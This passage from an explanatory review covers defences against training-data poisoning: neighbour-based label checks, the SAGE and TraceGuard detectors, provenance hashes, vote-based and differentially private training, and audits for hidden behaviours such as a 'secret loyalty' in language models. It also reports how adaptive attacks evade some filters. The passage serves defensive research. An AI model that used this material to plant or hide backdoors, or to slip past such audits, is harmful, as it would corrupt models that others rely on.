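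Unequal class sizes also weaken detection. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) describes neighbour tests as brittle when classes differ greatly in size, overlap heavily or consist of several clusters. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, protection weakened when the class under attack had less than 70% as many images as the others. Copying its images until the classes were equal in size largely solved this.

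*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) suggests asking experts to label flagged records near a boundary instead of deleting them. Suspicious records can also be relabelled without experts. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) gave each one the majority label of its neighbours. On three datasets, an attack that changed 20% of the labels raised the error rate to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level, and relabelling brought it back close to that level.

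Relabelling slightly raised the error rate on clean data, probably because it gave some genuine records the wrong label. The method also relied on a small trusted dataset to choose k.

### Comparing records with a few verified ones

SAGE, the detector that Han and colleagues propose, uses a small set of verified examples that includes poisoned images as well as clean ones. It works in four steps:

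1. Train a model on a separate collection of photographs, so that it represents images with the same label similarly.
2. Verify 22 images from the suspect dataset: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones.
3. Measure how similar every other image is to each verified image, and turn the similarities into a score.
4. Remove every image that scores at least 0.5.

The score is

score = (sum of e^(τs) over the verified poisoned images) / (sum of e^(τs) over all the verified images)

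where s is the similarity between two images, at most 1, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.9, it scores about 0.67 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is only 0.8, it scores about 0.42 and stays. SAGE doesn't fit a model to the 22 images, because so small a set would lead to overfitting.

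Han and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using three attacks at three strengths each. SAGE caught 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, or 1.5% to 2% of the dataset. Roughly 270 to 510 of the removed images (35% to 51%) were genuine. The gradient-based method of Yang and colleagues removed more than 9,000 images in every test.

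The effect on the attacks is harder to judge. One attack's success rate fell from 75% to 5% or less after SAGE removed about 840 images, but the model's accuracy also fell by 5.1 percentage points. In the same experiment, Peri and colleagues' test removed about 205 images, and accuracy fell by the same amount. Losing so few images is unlikely to explain either drop in accuracy, so some other difference in training probably contributed, and it may have weakened the attack too.

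In a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE caught only about half of the 250 poisoned images. The attack then succeeded in 2 of 20 trials instead of 6. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE lowered success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

The main difficulty is finding the first two poisoned images. In an annotation study that Han and colleagues cite, inspectors missed 86% of the poisoned images. At that rate, if 1% of a dataset were poisoned, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to find two. The clean examples also need to cover every class. In another test, choosing them at random instead of by class raised the number of genuine images lost from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

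Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if the verified clean set contains a poisoned image, or if an attacker makes the poisoned images more varied. They expect more variety to make each poisoned image less effective, but it would undermine SAGE's basic assumption that the verified examples resemble the rest.

### Filtering collections that nobody labelled

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a filter for image collections that software assembles without human labelling. One curation system started with trusted photographs and selected 142 million similar ones from 1.2 billion web images. An injected image that resembles the trusted ones could pass this kind of selection.

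The filter uses a pretrained model called ImageBind to turn each image into a list of numbers, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate normal images from altered ones. A support vector machine trained on 100 images classified the other 900 in the set without error. It was also the best of four classifiers on three much larger collections.

However, the screener needs examples of the kind of alteration to look for. The filters did well on images altered by a technique closely related to the one in their training examples, but worse on images altered by a third technique, which makes the smallest change that fools a classifier.

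The tests also provide little evidence about poisoning. Gupta and Passerone altered the images to fool existing classifiers, not to influence models trained on them, and they didn't train a model on the filtered data. In the larger tests, half of the images were altered, so precision could be much lower in a real collection, where altered images would be rare.

### Agreement between several rankings

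*TraceGuard* describes a method that needs no verified examples and applies to pairs of images and text, such as photographs with captions. A small number of injected pairs can usually change a model only if they teach it the same thing. This repetition can leave a pattern across the dataset even if each pair looks plausible.

The method uses pretrained models to calculate six features of each image-caption pair. One feature is how well the caption matches those of the ten most similar images. A caption about a sports car on a photograph of a dog will match poorly, because the captions of similar photographs will be about dogs. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, or whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its surroundings better.

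An unusual but genuine pair may stand out on one feature, so the method combines the six into five rankings and counts how many place a pair in their top 10%. It then chooses what share p of the data to treat as suspicious by making this quantity as large as possible:

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the suspicious pairs minus the average count among the rest. Suppose c is 4.3 for the top 5% of pairs, 3.9 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The results are 0.115, 0.19 and 0.04, so the method selects the top 10%.

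The selection is preliminary. If many of the suspicious pairs share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, every pair containing that phrase becomes a candidate for removal, including those the method ranked lower. The method can also end the selection where the feature values drop sharply.

Across 19 attacks, the method caught 98.4% of poisoned pairs on average and removed 5.4% of clean ones. Adjusting the amount removed to suit each dataset mattered most when much of the data was poisoned. When poisoned pairs from the BadCLIP++ attack made up 20% of the data, the method removed 20.07% of the data and caught every poisoned pair, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4%. Removing a fixed 5% left the success rate at 97.6%, because at least three-quarters of the poisoned pairs remained.

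The amount removed was often wrong in other tests:

| Attack | Share poisoned | Share removed | Poisoned pairs caught | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | 20.07% | 100% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four rates below 5% | 10% | 0% | 10% or slightly more |
| TokenSwap | 25% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| None, one source | 0% | 5–10% | – | 5–10% |
| None, four sources mixed | 0% | 20% | – | 20% |

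The second row is surprising, because the method caught every BadCLIP++ pair in the main comparison, where the published rates imply that only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Its success therefore seems to depend on the rest of the dataset as well as the amount of poison. It also depends on the pretrained model, since switching from one version of CLIP to another lowered recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%.

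High recall doesn't always stop an attack. In one case, the method caught 91% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack succeeded 94% of the time after filtering, compared with 93% before.

When attackers knew how the method worked, some of their attempts to evade it ruined the attack. But one version of another attack kept its strength while the method's recall fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

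### Where each record came from

Provenance records show where each item came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. They are most useful if collectors also save a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the item's contents. If a web address changes hands and the new owner replaces a photograph, the new file's hash won't match the saved one. Compressing the original photograph again also changes its hash, so strict checking rejects some genuine images.

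Provenance records let a screener test each account's submissions as a batch, as in the boat-loan example. But an injector could submit one record from each of 100 accounts, and the screener would need another way to connect the accounts.

Source records can also reduce false alarms. *TraceGuard* reports that the method removed 41% of the pairs from one collection of web images when that collection was part of a clean mixture of four sources, but only 5% when it processed the collection alone. A screener who knows each pair's source can process the sources separately.

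Provenance can't show that a source was honest, and it is hard to reconstruct once the data has been copied and merged. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the possibility that defenders can succeed only by recording all their training data. If so, AI companies may need to start building the systems to do this well in advance.

### Training that limits the influence of a few records

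A trainer can also leave injected records in the dataset and limit how much any small group of records can change the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which as few as 250 documents were enough to poison a language model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

One method splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. The rule that assigns a record to a part must depend only on that record, so that adding one record changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer can't change as long as

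number of injected records < (a − b)/2

Suppose a lender trains 100 models and 80 of them predict that an applicant will repay. The margin is 60 votes, so no set of 29 injected records could have changed the prediction, wherever the injector placed them. The guarantee does not depend on an outlier check or on any assumption about what injected records look like.

However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. A guarantee against 250 injected records would take more than 500 models, and training that many large language models would be extremely expensive. The method also limits the influence of rare genuine records. If only one past borrower resembles an applicant, that borrower can affect only one vote in a hundred.

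Differential privacy limits the effect of injected records by adding random noise during training. Adding one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the trainer chooses. For m records the limit is e^(mε). If ε is 0.1 and a harmful outcome has a 1% chance without injection, ten injected records can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. With 250 records, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

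Some methods instead change how a particular kind of model fits its data, but their guarantees depend on further assumptions. Paudice and colleagues cite a robust version of logistic regression that assumes the genuine data follow a certain distribution and the share of poisoned records is known. A linear regression method that repeatedly drops the records that fit worst also needs an estimate of how many records are poisoned.

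None of these limits helps much against an injector who can add a lot of data. A vote among 100 models can't guarantee an answer against more than 49 injected rows, and the LDSS ownership mark used about 440 in the smallest table.

### Auditing the trained model

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poisoned text that survived eleven data-level defences, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

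Auditors can check a trained model for unwanted behaviour by questioning it or examining its internal workings. Forethought suggests that today's audits could probably detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve somebody's interests, by questioning alone. It warns that this could change as models become more capable.

Changes that affect few queries are harder to find by querying the model. If injected records alter the answers to one query in a thousand, an auditor who tries 1,000 random queries will see about one altered answer, which may look like an ordinary mistake. A thief checking a model for an ownership mark has the same problem, because only the owner knows which queries to try.

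After a failed audit, the trainer also has to repair the model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen records without retraining from scratch, but Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical versions and found that they did not remove the effects of poisoning. The trainer may therefore have to retrain the model, and good provenance records would make it easier to decide which data to leave out.
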